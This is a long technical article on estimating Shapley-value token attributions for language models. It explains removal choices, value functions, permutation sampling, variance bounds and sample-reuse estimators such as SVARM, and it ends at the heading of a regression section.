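# Estimating Shapley values for models that read token sequences: sampling orderings, fitting a regression, and what each costs

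## What is being estimated when a token receives a Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint result among the participants who produced it. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 in work on game theory. Around 2010, machine-learning researchers began using it to explain single predictions. They treat the parts of a model's input as the participants and the model's output as the result, and give each part a number for its share. For models that read language, the parts are usually tokens, the words and word fragments into which software splits a text before the model processes it. Someone auditing a sentiment classifier can use these numbers to see how much each word moved the model towards labelling a review "negative".

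Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output on every possible subset of the tokens. The number of subsets doubles with each additional token, so almost everyone uses estimates. One family of estimators, permutation sampling, adds tokens in random orders and averages the effect of each addition. The other, best known as KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on random subsets. Both estimate the same quantity, and a poor choice of that quantity can make a token attribution wrong before any sampling begins.

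### Players, coalitions and the formula

Calculating a Shapley value requires a set of players and a value function. Players are the units of the input that receive credit, which can be tokens, whole words or longer spans. The number of players, n, can be smaller than L, the number of tokens the model reads, because some tokens may not belong to any player. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, study models that answer questions about images. They treat only the words of the question and patches of the image as players, and keep the answer instruction and chat formatting in place throughout.

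A coalition S is a subset of the players that stays in the input while the others are absent. The value function v(S) gives the model's output, as one number, when only coalition S is present. One computation of v(S) is an evaluation, and it usually costs one run of the model, known as a forward pass. When player i joins coalition S, the value moves from v(S) to v(S ∪ {i}), and the difference is i's marginal contribution to S. The Shapley value φᵢ is a weighted sum of these differences over all coalitions that lack i:

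$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all players and |S| is the size of the coalition. The fraction is a weight, equal to the probability that the players ahead of i are exactly the members of S when all n players are lined up in random order. So φᵢ is i's marginal contribution averaged over all orderings of the players. Every coalition size from 0 to n−1 carries the same total weight, 1/n, so a token's effect on a nearly empty input counts as much as its effect on a nearly complete one.

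These joining orders are used only to calculate the Shapley value. Whichever token joins first, the model receives the included tokens in their original reading order.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, which Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, restate for financial text:

- Efficiency: the Shapley values add up to v(all players) minus v(no players).
- Symmetry: two players with equal marginal contributions to every coalition containing neither of them receive equal values.
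- Dummy: a player whose marginal contribution is always zero receives zero.
- Linearity: if a value function is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs.

Because Shapley values are linear in the model's output, someone who wants to know why a classifier preferred one class to another can subtract one class's attributions from the other's, as Chen and Guo point out, without computing new Shapley values for the difference.

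### A worked example: "not very good"

Take a sentiment classifier and let v(S) be its log-odds for "positive", the logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by the probability of "negative". Zero means undecided. With three words there are eight coalitions, and suppose the classifier scores them like this:

| Words present | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 3 |
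| not very | −1 |
| not good | −2 |
| very good | 4 |
| not very good | −1 |

For n = 3 the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each single word, and 1/3 for joining the other two together. The marginal contributions follow by subtraction:

| Player | Joins nobody (1/3) | Joins one word (1/6 each) | Joins both others (1/3) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −1 after "very", −5 after "good" | −5 | −3 |
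| very | 0 | 0 after "not", 1 after "good" | 1 | 0.5 |
| good | 3 | −1 after "not", 4 after "very" | 0 | 1.5 |

The sum for "not" is (1/3)(−1) + (1/6)(−1) + (1/6)(−5) + (1/3)(−5) = −3. For "very" it is (1/6)(1) + (1/3)(1) = 0.5, and for "good" it is (1/3)(3) + (1/6)(−1) + (1/6)(4) = 1.5. The three values add up to −1, which is v(all) − v(none), as efficiency requires.

The 1.5 is the weighted average of the marginal contributions of "good", which are 3, −1, 4 and 0. Adding the word does not raise the score by 1.5 in any of the coalitions.

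A cheaper method is to remove each word once from the full sentence and record the drop. That gives −5 for "not", 1 for "very" and 0 for "good". "Good" gets 0 only because "not very" already scores −1 without it, so the 0 doesn't mean that "good" plays no part. The figures also add up to −4, when the model's output moved by only −1. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) prove in *llmSHAP* that this leave-one-out method keeps symmetry and the dummy property but breaks efficiency. The Shapley value avoids the problem by including all the smaller coalitions too, but evaluating them costs money.

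### Ways of removing a token

The table above took the eight numbers as given, but a real classifier does not come with them. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, stress that a machine-learning model is not itself a coalitional game, so someone has to define one from it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to analyse, and how to summarise each feature's influence. Choosing Shapley values settles how to summarise influence but leaves the other two choices open.

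The most direct way to remove a token is to delete it. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, do this with prompts to large language models, joining the remaining tokens and submitting the shortened prompt. Another way is to replace the token with a placeholder. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, replace each absent word with a padding token, which is normally used to bring texts to equal length. Others use the mask token that some models saw during training. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues leave the token in place and set its entry in the attention mask to zero, so that the rest of the network cannot use it. In all these cases, each evaluation takes one forward pass.

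The choice matters because these methods give the model different texts. In the example, deleting "very" leaves "not good", a common phrase. Replacing it with a mask token leaves "not [MASK] good", and the classifier might well treat the mask as an adverb. If it then scores the text −1 instead of −2 and the other seven scores stay the same, the Shapley value of "very" falls by two thirds, from 0.5 to about 0.17. "Not" moves from −3 to −2.83 and "good" from 1.5 to 1.67.

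A replacement can also be an ordinary word, and then the attribution explicitly compares two wordings. Chen and Guo explain the score that FinBERT, a sentiment model for financial text, gives to a sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter. That sentence scores 0.94, and their comparison text, in which the company reports a financial statement for the year, scores −0.04. "Strong" receives 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02, which add up to the 0.98 difference between the two scores. The 0.05 is the effect of using "earnings" instead of "financial statement", and a different comparison text would have produced a different figure.

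To avoid depending on one arbitrary substitute, some researchers average over many. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) proposes this to correct the misleading results of fixed replacements. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) uses a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding text. A word's attribution then measures what the word adds beyond what its neighbours already made likely. Averaging also takes more computation, since an evaluation with 20 sampled replacements requires 20 forward passes of the explained model, plus the work of generating the replacements.

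*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two versions of this averaging, one in which the replacements depend on the tokens still present and one in which they come from a distribution that ignores those tokens. Chen and colleagues examine the consequences of each. If replacements depend on the remaining input, correlated features share credit, even when the model never uses some of them. In their linear example, a feature with a coefficient of zero receives as much credit as the closely correlated feature that the model does use. Something similar can happen with text. If a classifier reacts only to "Francisco", and "San" is present but "Francisco" is absent, a language model will often fill the gap with "Francisco", so "San" receives credit because it makes "Francisco" likely. That is useful for someone looking for indirect sources of information but misleading for someone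 debugging the classifier. Replacements that ignore the context avoid this sharing but produce stranger sentences.

Replacing tokens with a language model's predictions also has practical limits. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) notes that a likely replacement sometimes makes sense only if another part of the sentence changes too, and that a model that predicts word fragments may fail to produce a whole word.

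Evidence is mixed on how much the choice of removal method matters in practice. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compares two ways of removing unimportant tokens when testing explanations: cutting off attention to them, and replacing them with random tokens. The difference was small for Mistral 7B. For the older GPT-2, random tokens made the explanations look slightly less faithful, but the ranking of explanation methods stayed the same. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tried six removal methods on 100 questions about images. From the Shapley values they computed one score per question, which is positive when the text pulls the model towards the answer it would give without seeing the image. The other five methods ranked the questions almost as attention masking did, with rank correlations between 0.95 and 0.99. Yet the average score on wrongly answered questions was +0.18 with attention masking and −0.15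 when tokens were replaced with average embeddings, so the removal method determined whether the text appeared, on average, to pull the model towards that answer. Methods that rank whole questions similarly may also still give different values to individual tokens.

### Which output to explain

The value function also has to turn the model's output into one number. This is easy with a classifier, which produces a class score in a single forward pass, but the choice between log-odds and probability affects the Shapley values. Converting the log-odds of "not very good" into probabilities gives the three words Shapley values of about −0.49, 0.05 and 0.21. "Not" now weighs 2.4 times as much as "good", up from exactly twice as much. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so going from "good" to "very good" adds a full unit of log-odds but only 0.03 in probability.

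For a model that writes text, one option is to take an answer it has already given and ask how likely that answer remains when part of the prompt is missing. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\bigl(y_t \mid y_{<t},\,x_S\bigr)$$

where y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the original answer and x_S is the prompt reduced to coalition S. With T = 1 this is the log-probability of a class, so the classifier is a special case. The sum needs no writing by the model. The answer goes in after the prompt, and one forward pass yields the probability of every answer token at once. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues put the extra cost at a factor of (L+T)/L, a few percent at most in their setting, where the image dominates the input. The ratio is less kind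 to a 20-token prompt with a 200-token answer, which makes the model process eleven times as many tokens.

Because the outputs for each coalition can be saved, a second value function often takes almost no extra computation. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues use the same stored runs to measure both how close each coalition brings the model to its text-only answer and how far it pushes the model away from the correct answer.

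Many commercial models return text but no probabilities. The usual workaround is to have the model write a new answer for each coalition and measure its similarity to the original. Horovicz and Goldshmidt compare the two answers by the words they share, giving more weight to rare words. Naudot and colleagues compare the answers' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. Each evaluation then requires generating a whole answer, typically one token at a time.

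Similarity is also a rougher measure than it appears. "The drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" share almost all their words, so a word-overlap score barely changes when the answer reverses, and a correct paraphrase can score lower than the reversed answer.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt estimate a token's value as the average similarity over sampled coalitions that contain it, minus the average over those that do not. When the sample includes every coalition, this weights all coalitions equally, whereas the Shapley formula weights them by size. The result is a sensible measure of importance, but it generally differs from the Shapley value, despite the method's name.

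Language models usually pick their words at random, so the same coalition can receive two different values. Naudot and colleagues show that this can break efficiency. In the sum of all Shapley values, each intermediate v(S) appears with a plus sign and again with a minus sign, and the two cancel only if they are the same number. They therefore store the first result for each coalition and reuse it, which also reduces 24 calls to 8 for three words. This restores efficiency exactly for that one set of random answers. The stored values are still noisy, however, and a second run with an empty store may give different attributions that also satisfy efficiency. Averaging several answers per coalition would reduce the noise but require several generations per evaluation.

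Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how much the choice of output changes the ranking of text spans, using a regression-based method for a summarisation model and a local variant of the Shapley value for a question-answering model. The rankings from two similarity measures, one based on embeddings and the other on a separate summarisation model, had correlations with each other of 0.75 and 0.83 in the two settings. Rankings based on log-probability differed clearly from those based on any of the similarity measures. Log-probability also performed best when the researchers judged the explanations by other measures, and they recommend it wherever probabilities are available. However, their 88 human participants rated the explanations based on embedding similarity as more faithful. Those ratings reflect what people found convincing, so log-probability remains the better default for finding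 out what the model responds to.

### Broken sentences

Whatever the output, most coalitions are not sentences anyone would write. *Finding Structure in Language Models* gives the example "This movie great", which is missing only a short verb. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) reports that deleting random words noticeably shifted the model's internal summary of a text, while deleting a whole sentence with the same number of words made little difference. This is one argument for using longer spans as players.

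In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain why such inputs are a problem for explanations in particular. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains its judgements by replacing the word with a mask token. Each attribution is the word's score minus the score of a lone mask. But the mask never occurred in the sentiment data, so its score reflects the model's starting weights and the settings of the training run. Two equally good classifiers could therefore give different explanations of the same word because their starting weights or training settings differed.

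The effect reaches longer texts through v(none), the score of the empty input. If the classifier in the worked example had scored an empty input at +1 instead of 0, each of the three words would have lost a third of a point, and "very" would have dropped from 0.5 to 0.17, even though the model would process the sentence the same way. Naudot and colleagues accept the score of the empty prompt as the reference point, reasoning that an empty string is still a valid input. That is reasonable, but v(none) is worth checking before trusting anything measured from it.

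In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) document a more systematic version, in which removing parts of the input pushes predictions towards one class. In their clearest case, a model that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. They also studied the language model Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, replacing removed words with a placeholder string.

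Hase and colleagues train the model on texts with most tokens removed, so that such inputs resemble its training data, and lose 0.7 points of accuracy on average over six datasets. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and fit a small linear correction to its outputs, which brings predictions on inputs with missing tokens closer to those on intact inputs. With either method, the attributions describe the retrained or corrected model, so they don't explain the original if that is the one in use.

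### Positions

Deleting a token also moves every token after it. When "very" is deleted from "not very good", "good" moves next to "not", so the change in v combines the loss of "very" with the new distance between its neighbours. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) calls separating these effects a major challenge. Placeholders and attention masks can keep the remaining tokens in place, which makes them preferable when position matters. Even then, as Sridhar and colleagues observe, the effect of a removal depends on where in the text it happens.

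Even if tokens could be removed perfectly, another position effect would remain. Ordinary Shapley values hold the reading order fixed, so they cannot separate the effect of a token's identity from the effect of its position. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy game in which a player draws three hats, then a bag, then two right-hand gloves. A hat is worth 3 points and a matching pair of gloves is worth 2, but only if they come after the bag. The hats came too early and the gloves do not match, so every coalition scores zero and every item has a Shapley value of zero. The hats and gloves receive the same value, even though the hats would have scored after the bag and the gloves would not have scored in any order.

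OrdShap shuffles the items in a sequence as well as removing them. It computes each item's average marginal contribution at each position, then reports the mean of these averages over all positions and the slope of a straight line fitted to them. In one example, a model predicts the length of a patient's hospital stay from a sequence of tests and medications. KernelSHAP gave a bedside glucose test a high score, and OrdShap attributed most of that score to the test's late position in the record.

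Shuffling the sentences in film reviews, with each sentence treated as a player, barely changed the model's output. OrdShap's average score there was slightly better than KernelSHAP's on one measure and slightly worse on another. Shuffling the words within a sentence would change the output far more, but it would produce the kind of broken text that Hase and colleagues warn against. OrdShap seems best suited to data such as medical records, where events could conceivably have occurred in a different order.

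Better estimation does not fix any of these problems. An estimator receives only values of v, so more evaluations bring it closer to the Shapley values of whatever game produced them. The four axioms do not prevent the problems either. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the axioms hold for the game under every method of removal, and that a property of the game need not be a property of the model. If a value function is built on meaningless inputs, its Shapley values are uninformative even though they satisfy efficiency and symmetry.

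### The cost of exact values

With the value function settled, the exact calculation is simple to describe: evaluate every coalition once, store the results and apply the formula. There are 2ⁿ coalitions. Yang and colleagues needed about 3.47 seconds for 200 evaluations of a BERT classifier on an A100 graphics processor, or roughly 17 milliseconds each. At that rate the full calculation takes:

| Players n | Coalitions 2ⁿ | Time |
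|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 18 seconds |
| 20 | about 1.05 million | 5 hours |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 7 months |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 600 years |

Hardware that runs a thousand times faster allows only ten more tokens, and the limit is lower still if each evaluation is a whole generation. An efficient method that works for every possible game is unlikely to exist, since computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general, and nobody knows an efficient method for any NP-hard problem. A full paragraph of single tokens is too long to compute exactly, but grouping tokens into spans lowers n and can make a short text feasible.

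The same values can be computed in two other ways. The first is to take the plain average of a player's marginal contributions over all n! joining orders. In the example, the six orders give −1 three times and −5 three times for "not", which averages to −3. The second is to fit a particular weighted least-squares regression, which predicts v(S) from the list of players present and forces the coefficients to add up to v(all) − v(none). Those coefficients are the Shapley values. Done in full, neither method takes less computation than the subset formula, but we can estimate the average from a sample of orders and fit the regression to a sample of coalitions.

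## Averaging over random orderings of the tokens

Permutation sampling relies on the Shapley value being an average over all orderings of the players, which follows from the weights in the formula. Take a player i and a coalition S that lacks it. The members of S can fill the first |S| places in |S|! ways, i comes next, and the remaining players can follow in (n−|S|−1)! ways. So exactly the members of S come before i in |S|!(n−|S|−1)! of the n! orderings, and that share is the weight of S in the formula. A sum over orderings therefore needs no weights:

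$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

Here π is an ordering and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players that come before i in π. Permutation sampling draws K of the n! orderings at random and averages over them.

### The algorithm, run by hand

1. Evaluate v(no players) and v(all players) once and store both.
2. Draw an ordering of the n players, with all n! orderings equally likely.
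3. Start from the empty coalition and add the players one at a time in that order. Credit each player with the change in v when it joins.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for K orderings, then divide each player's total credit by K.

Suppose K = 2 and the draws for "not very good" come out like this:

| Ordering drawn | v along the way | not | very | good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very, good, not | 0, 0, 4, −1 | −5 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
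| good, not, very | 0, 3, −2, −1 | −5 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Average | | −5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −1 |

The exact values are −3, 0.5 and 1.5. In both sampled orderings, "good" comes before "not", and adding "not" after "good" lowers the model's output the most, so the estimates for both words are too large in magnitude. Two random orderings will both have "good" before "not" a quarter of the time.

The estimates still add up to the correct total. Within one ordering, each intermediate value is added when one player joins and subtracted when the next does, so the intermediate values cancel and efficiency holds exactly for every ordering and for their average. They cancel even with a language model that picks its words at random, because both steps use the same number. A correct sum is therefore no evidence that the individual values are accurate.

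One ordering gives a marginal contribution for every token and passes through n+1 coalitions. The first and last coalitions are the same in every ordering, so each ordering adds n−1 new evaluations, and K orderings take K(n−1)+2. The example took six. A text of 50 tokens with 100 orderings takes 4,902, or about 85 seconds at the speed Yang and colleagues measured for BERT. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that reusing each value for the next player takes half as many evaluations as computing every marginal contribution from scratch.

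Different orderings sometimes pass through the same coalition, so *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) recommends storing every v(S). For 50 tokens and 100 orderings, this saves only about 120 of the 4,902 evaluations, nearly all of them on coalitions of one token or 49. Repeats are much more common with few players. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) reports a median largest error below 0.001 after 3,000 orderings of a seven-player game. Those orderings require 18,002 values, but the game has only 128 coalitions, so the exact calculation takes less computation and has no error.

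Stopping an ordering early also saves computation, but it is riskier. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* describes a truncated version by Ghorbani and Zou, which assigns zero to all later players once the running value comes close to v(all players). This works for games whose value climbs to its final level and stays there, but text often behaves differently. In the example, "not" alone scores −1, the same as the full phrase. Truncation would stop the ordering "not, good, very" after one word and assign zero to the other two, whose actual contributions are −1 and 1. Over all six orderings, "very" would fall from 0.5 to 0.33 and "good" would rise to 1.67. Sampling more orderings would not correct these errors.

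### Where the method came from

In 1960, Mann and Shapley used random sampling to estimate voting power in the US electoral college. Castro, Gómez and Tejada turned it into a general method for cooperative games in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) applies much the same method, with whole datasets as the players.

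Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) extended the method to explain single predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. They replace absent features with random values, so v(S) is itself an average over many model runs. They draw one random replacement with each ordering instead of computing that average for each coalition, so the final average is over both orderings and replacements.

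The same trick works for text if the substitutes for absent tokens are random and do not depend on the tokens still present. Using 20 forward passes across 20 orderings, each with its own substitute text, gives a lower variance than using all 20 on one coalition. The empty coalition then has a new value for each ordering, so the number of forward passes rises slightly to Kn+1.

### Variance and the number of orderings

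Each ordering comes up with probability 1/n!, so the expected contribution of player i in a random ordering is the sum in the formula above, which is φᵢ itself. An average of K such contributions has the same expectation. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any K, even K = 1. If σᵢ² is the variance of i's marginal contribution across orderings, and the draws are independent, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{K}$$

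In the example, the contributions of "not" are −1 and −5 equally often, so their variance is 4. Estimating its Shapley value with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 orderings. The same standard error takes about 360 orderings for "good" and 25 for "very", which always contributes 0 or 1. Halving any of these errors takes four times as many orderings.

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, derive guarantees that hold for a finite number of orderings. One uses Hoeffding's inequality and requires only the range r of a player's marginal contributions, the gap between the largest and the smallest. The estimate lies within ε of the Shapley value with probability at least 1−δ if

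$$K\ \ge\ \frac{r^2\,\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

If v is a probability, contributions lie between −1 and 1, so r = 2. Keeping the error to at most 0.05 with 95% probability then takes 2,952 orderings. For 50 tokens, that means 144,650 evaluations, or about 42 minutes at the BERT speed. The bound does not depend on n, so a text of 500 tokens needs no more orderings, although each ordering takes about ten times as many evaluations. The bound applies to each token separately. Replacing δ with δ/50 makes it cover all 50 tokens together and raises K to 6,081.

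These numbers are high because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for a token that adds 1 in half the orderings and subtracts 1 in the other half, which few tokens do. Maleki and colleagues' other bound, from Chebyshev's inequality, uses the variance and requires K ≥ σ²/(δε²). For a token whose contributions have a standard deviation of 0.1, this means 80 orderings for the same accuracy. But nobody knows σ² in advance, and estimating it from the sampled orderings weakens the guarantee. Log-odds have no fixed range, so Hoeffding's bound can't be calculated for them unless someone can supply r.

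Štrumbelj and Kononenko's data suggest that the worst case is far from typical. In the worst case, they need about 65,000 samples per feature to keep the error below 0.01 with 99% probability. They measured the variances on 23 data sets. Summed over all features, the variances for the hardest model to explain ranged from 0.14 to 1.62, with no sign of increasing with the number of features. The sum was 0.28 for a heart-rhythm data set with 279 features, so about 18,000 samples would cover all of them, compared with 18 million in the worst case.

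We can expect something like this if adding a feature never lowers the predicted probability. The contributions in one ordering are then never negative and add up to at most 1, so their squares, and therefore the variances, also add up to at most 1. Having more features makes the average contribution smaller without raising this bound. However, words like "not" break the assumption, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko studied small classifiers on tabular data. The argument is encouraging for language models, but it doesn't replace measuring the variance.

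The 65,000 figure also relies on the central limit theorem, as did the original error bound by Castro and colleagues. Maleki and colleagues object that the theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples, which leaves an unknown error at any finite number. This hardly matters with tens of thousands of samples, but it can matter a great deal with 20 orderings and a token that affects the output only in a rare combination with other tokens. All 20 orderings may miss that combination, and the estimated variance is then zero.

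### Tokens with no effect, and ties

A token that never changes v, whichever other tokens are present, contributes zero in every ordering, so its estimate is exact after a single ordering.

A token that contributes zero in one ordering can still have a nonzero Shapley value. "Very" contributed zero in the first ordering above, but its Shapley value is 0.5. In real models, few tokens have no effect at all, since deleting even an irrelevant word moves its neighbours. Most irrelevant tokens will therefore end up with values near zero rather than exactly zero.

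Estimates from sampled orderings satisfy symmetry only on average. In "a very very good film", deleting either "very" leaves the same text, so the two have equal Shapley values. Their estimates will usually differ, though, and one will rank above the other by chance. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* makes this point about two data sources with equal values. Sampling more orderings cannot establish which "very" has the higher value, because the two values are equal.

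### Choosing the samples more carefully

Sampling K orderings gives every token K contributions, even if fewer would be enough. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, sample each feature separately instead. After a few trial samples for each feature, they give each new sample to the feature where it will reduce the expected error most. In their tests, this helped much more than replacing random numbers with Sobol sequences, which cover the possibilities more evenly, and combining the two methods worked best.

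Separate sampling needs two evaluations per contribution, about twice as many as walking through an ordering, so it is more accurate for the same number of evaluations only when few tokens matter. Suppose 10 of 50 tokens have contributions with variance σ² and the other 40 have no effect. With 4,902 evaluations, we can sample 100 orderings and estimate each of the ten Shapley values with variance σ²/100. The same number of evaluations gives 2,451 separate samples. Ten trial samples on each token with no effect use up 400, which leaves about 205 for each of the ten and a variance of σ²/205. If all 50 tokens mattered equally, each would get only about 49 samples, and the variance would be about twice that from using orderings. Separate sampling also loses exact efficiency, since the contributions no longer come from the same orderings.

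Another source of error is position. A random sample may place a token early more often than late, and its contribution often depends on how many others are already there. Stratified sampling fixes the number of samples at each position and averages the results:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\bigl(\text{mean contribution of } i \text{ when } k \text{ players precede it}\bigr)$$

For "not", the three means are −1, −3 and −5. The differences between them account for 2.67 of the variance of 4 in its contribution, and taking equal numbers of samples at each position removes that part. The other 1.33 comes from second place, where the contribution of "not" depends on whether "very" or "good" went first. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) proves that, with a suitable division of the samples, stratifying never gives a higher variance than permutation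 sampling.

Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues concentrate the samples where contributions vary most, and report gains of around 30% on average and over 80% at best (*Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*). *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes a two-stage version that uses a first round of samples to estimate the variance at each position, then divides the remaining samples accordingly.

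The number of samples required is a serious obstacle for text. Fifty tokens with 50 positions each make 2,500 groups, and estimating a variance takes at least two samples per group. Mitchell and colleagues put the minimum at 2n² contributions, which is 5,000 here, and left the method out for their data sets with 90 and 107 features.

Mitchell and colleagues use whole orderings but choose ones that differ from each other. They measure the similarity of two orderings by counting the pairs of players that appear in the same order in both. Using kernel herding, they draw 25 random candidates at each step and keep the one least similar to the orderings already chosen.

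The orthogonal method treats orderings of n tokens as points on a sphere in n−1 dimensions, with each ordering opposite its reverse. It draws n−1 random directions at right angles to one another, takes the two opposite points on the sphere along each direction, and sorts each point's coordinates to get an ordering. This gives 2(n−1) well-separated orderings. Each is uniformly random on its own, so the estimate is unbiased.

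On six data sets with decision-tree models, they compared these methods with sampling each ordering together with its reverse. The orthogonal method performed about as well as this paired sampling with small samples and better on all six data sets with larger ones. Kernel herding did well with 8 or 10 features but worse with 90 or 107. It also took 85 seconds to choose 1,000 orderings of 50 players, while the orthogonal method took 0.35 seconds.

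Mitchell and colleagues left out language tasks because Shapley values are hard to compute and interpret with so many features. But they give a measure of how unevenly a set of orderings is spread, and an upper bound on the error is proportional to it. For 100 orderings of 50 players, the orthogonal method lowers this measure by 16% compared with reversed pairs. For 200 players the reduction is under 4%, probably because 100 orderings are only about a quarter of a complete orthogonal set, which has 398. The orthogonal method therefore probably helps little when the text is long and few orderings are sampled.

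### Using every evaluation for every token

In a walk through an ordering, each intermediate evaluation serves two tokens, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. Yet v(S) could count towards the estimate of every token, because the Shapley formula splits into two averages:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_S\,v(S\cup\{i\})\;-\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_S\,v(S)$$

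where w_S is the usual Shapley weight. The first sum is the average output with i present and the second is the average output without it. For "not" they are −1.17 and 1.83, and the difference is −3 as before. An evaluated coalition can now update the first average of every token inside it and the second average of every token outside. Wang and Jia called this maximum sample reuse in 2023. They applied it to the Banzhaf value, which resembles the Shapley value but weights all coalitions equally.

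Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, adapt the idea to Shapley values in an algorithm called SVARM. Large coalitions contain a given token more often than small ones do, but the Shapley value gives every size equal weight, so SVARM alternates between two ways of drawing coalitions. For the averages with a token present, it draws size s with probability proportional to 1/s, which exactly offsets the s/n chance that the coalition includes the token. For the averages with the token absent, it uses a probability proportional to 1/(n−s). With 50 tokens, one evaluation updates about 11 of them on average.

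Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that the variance of a SVARM estimate from m evaluations is at most

$$\frac{2H_n}{m-2n}\,\bigl(\sigma_{i+}^2+\sigma_{i-}^2\bigr),\qquad H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$$

The factor H_n in SVARM's formula grows only logarithmically and is about 4.5 for 50 tokens, while the variance of permutation sampling is roughly nσᵢ²/m. This difference in scaling strongly favors SVARM for long inputs, but the formulas also use different variances. In permutation sampling, σᵢ² is the variance of the token's effect, whereas SVARM's formula uses the variances of the output itself, with the token present and with it absent.

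Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, explain why this can make reuse worse. The variance of basic maximum sample reuse scales with v(S)², while the variance from sampling marginal contributions depends on squared differences in v between neighbouring coalitions, which are generally much smaller. SVARM's separate averages cancel any constant added to v, but not the variation caused by other tokens.

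Suppose only the word "terrible" matters in a 50-word review, with v = −4 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. Permutation sampling gets all 50 words exactly right from one ordering, because no word's contribution depends on the order. SVARM also gets "terrible" exactly right. But for "film", SVARM computes its two averages from different sets of coalitions, and by chance "terrible" will appear in a larger share of one set than of the other. With 4,902 evaluations, each average uses about 530 outputs with a variance of 4, so "film" typically gets a value around 0.12 above or below zero. The other 48 irrelevant words get similar errors, so any ranking among them is meaningless.

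Reuse is worthwhile when a token's contribution varies a lot relative to how much the output varies. If the output varies equally with and without the token, SVARM is the better choice for 50 players, according to the formulas, once the variance of the token's contribution exceeds about 37% of the variance of the output.

Stratified SVARM, a refinement by Kolpaczki and colleagues, keeps separate averages for each coalition size. Outputs for coalitions of the same size tend to be more alike, and each evaluation now updates the estimates for all n tokens. The algorithm also evaluates every coalition of size 1, n−1 and n, so those parts of the calculation are exact. In the "terrible" example, drawing the other coalition sizes uniformly would roughly halve the noise on "film".

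In *One Sample Fits All*, Li and Yu (2024) consider it essential to reuse each evaluation for every player and to avoid large multiplying factors in the formula. Their estimator, which also averages by coalition size, needs on the order of n log n evaluations to bring the combined error of all the Shapley values below a fixed threshold, assuming v stays within fixed limits. This improves on earlier guarantees, but such reuse is not essential for every game. If v is a probability and adding a token never lowers it, the variances add up to at most 1, and permutation sampling needs a number of evaluations proportional to n to reach a fixed combined error.

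Witter and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting a prediction of v(S) from each output before averaging, so only the prediction error contributes to the variance. The simplest prediction sums one number per token present, and KernelSHAP finds such numbers by regression.

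## Fitting a weighted regression to random subsets of tokens

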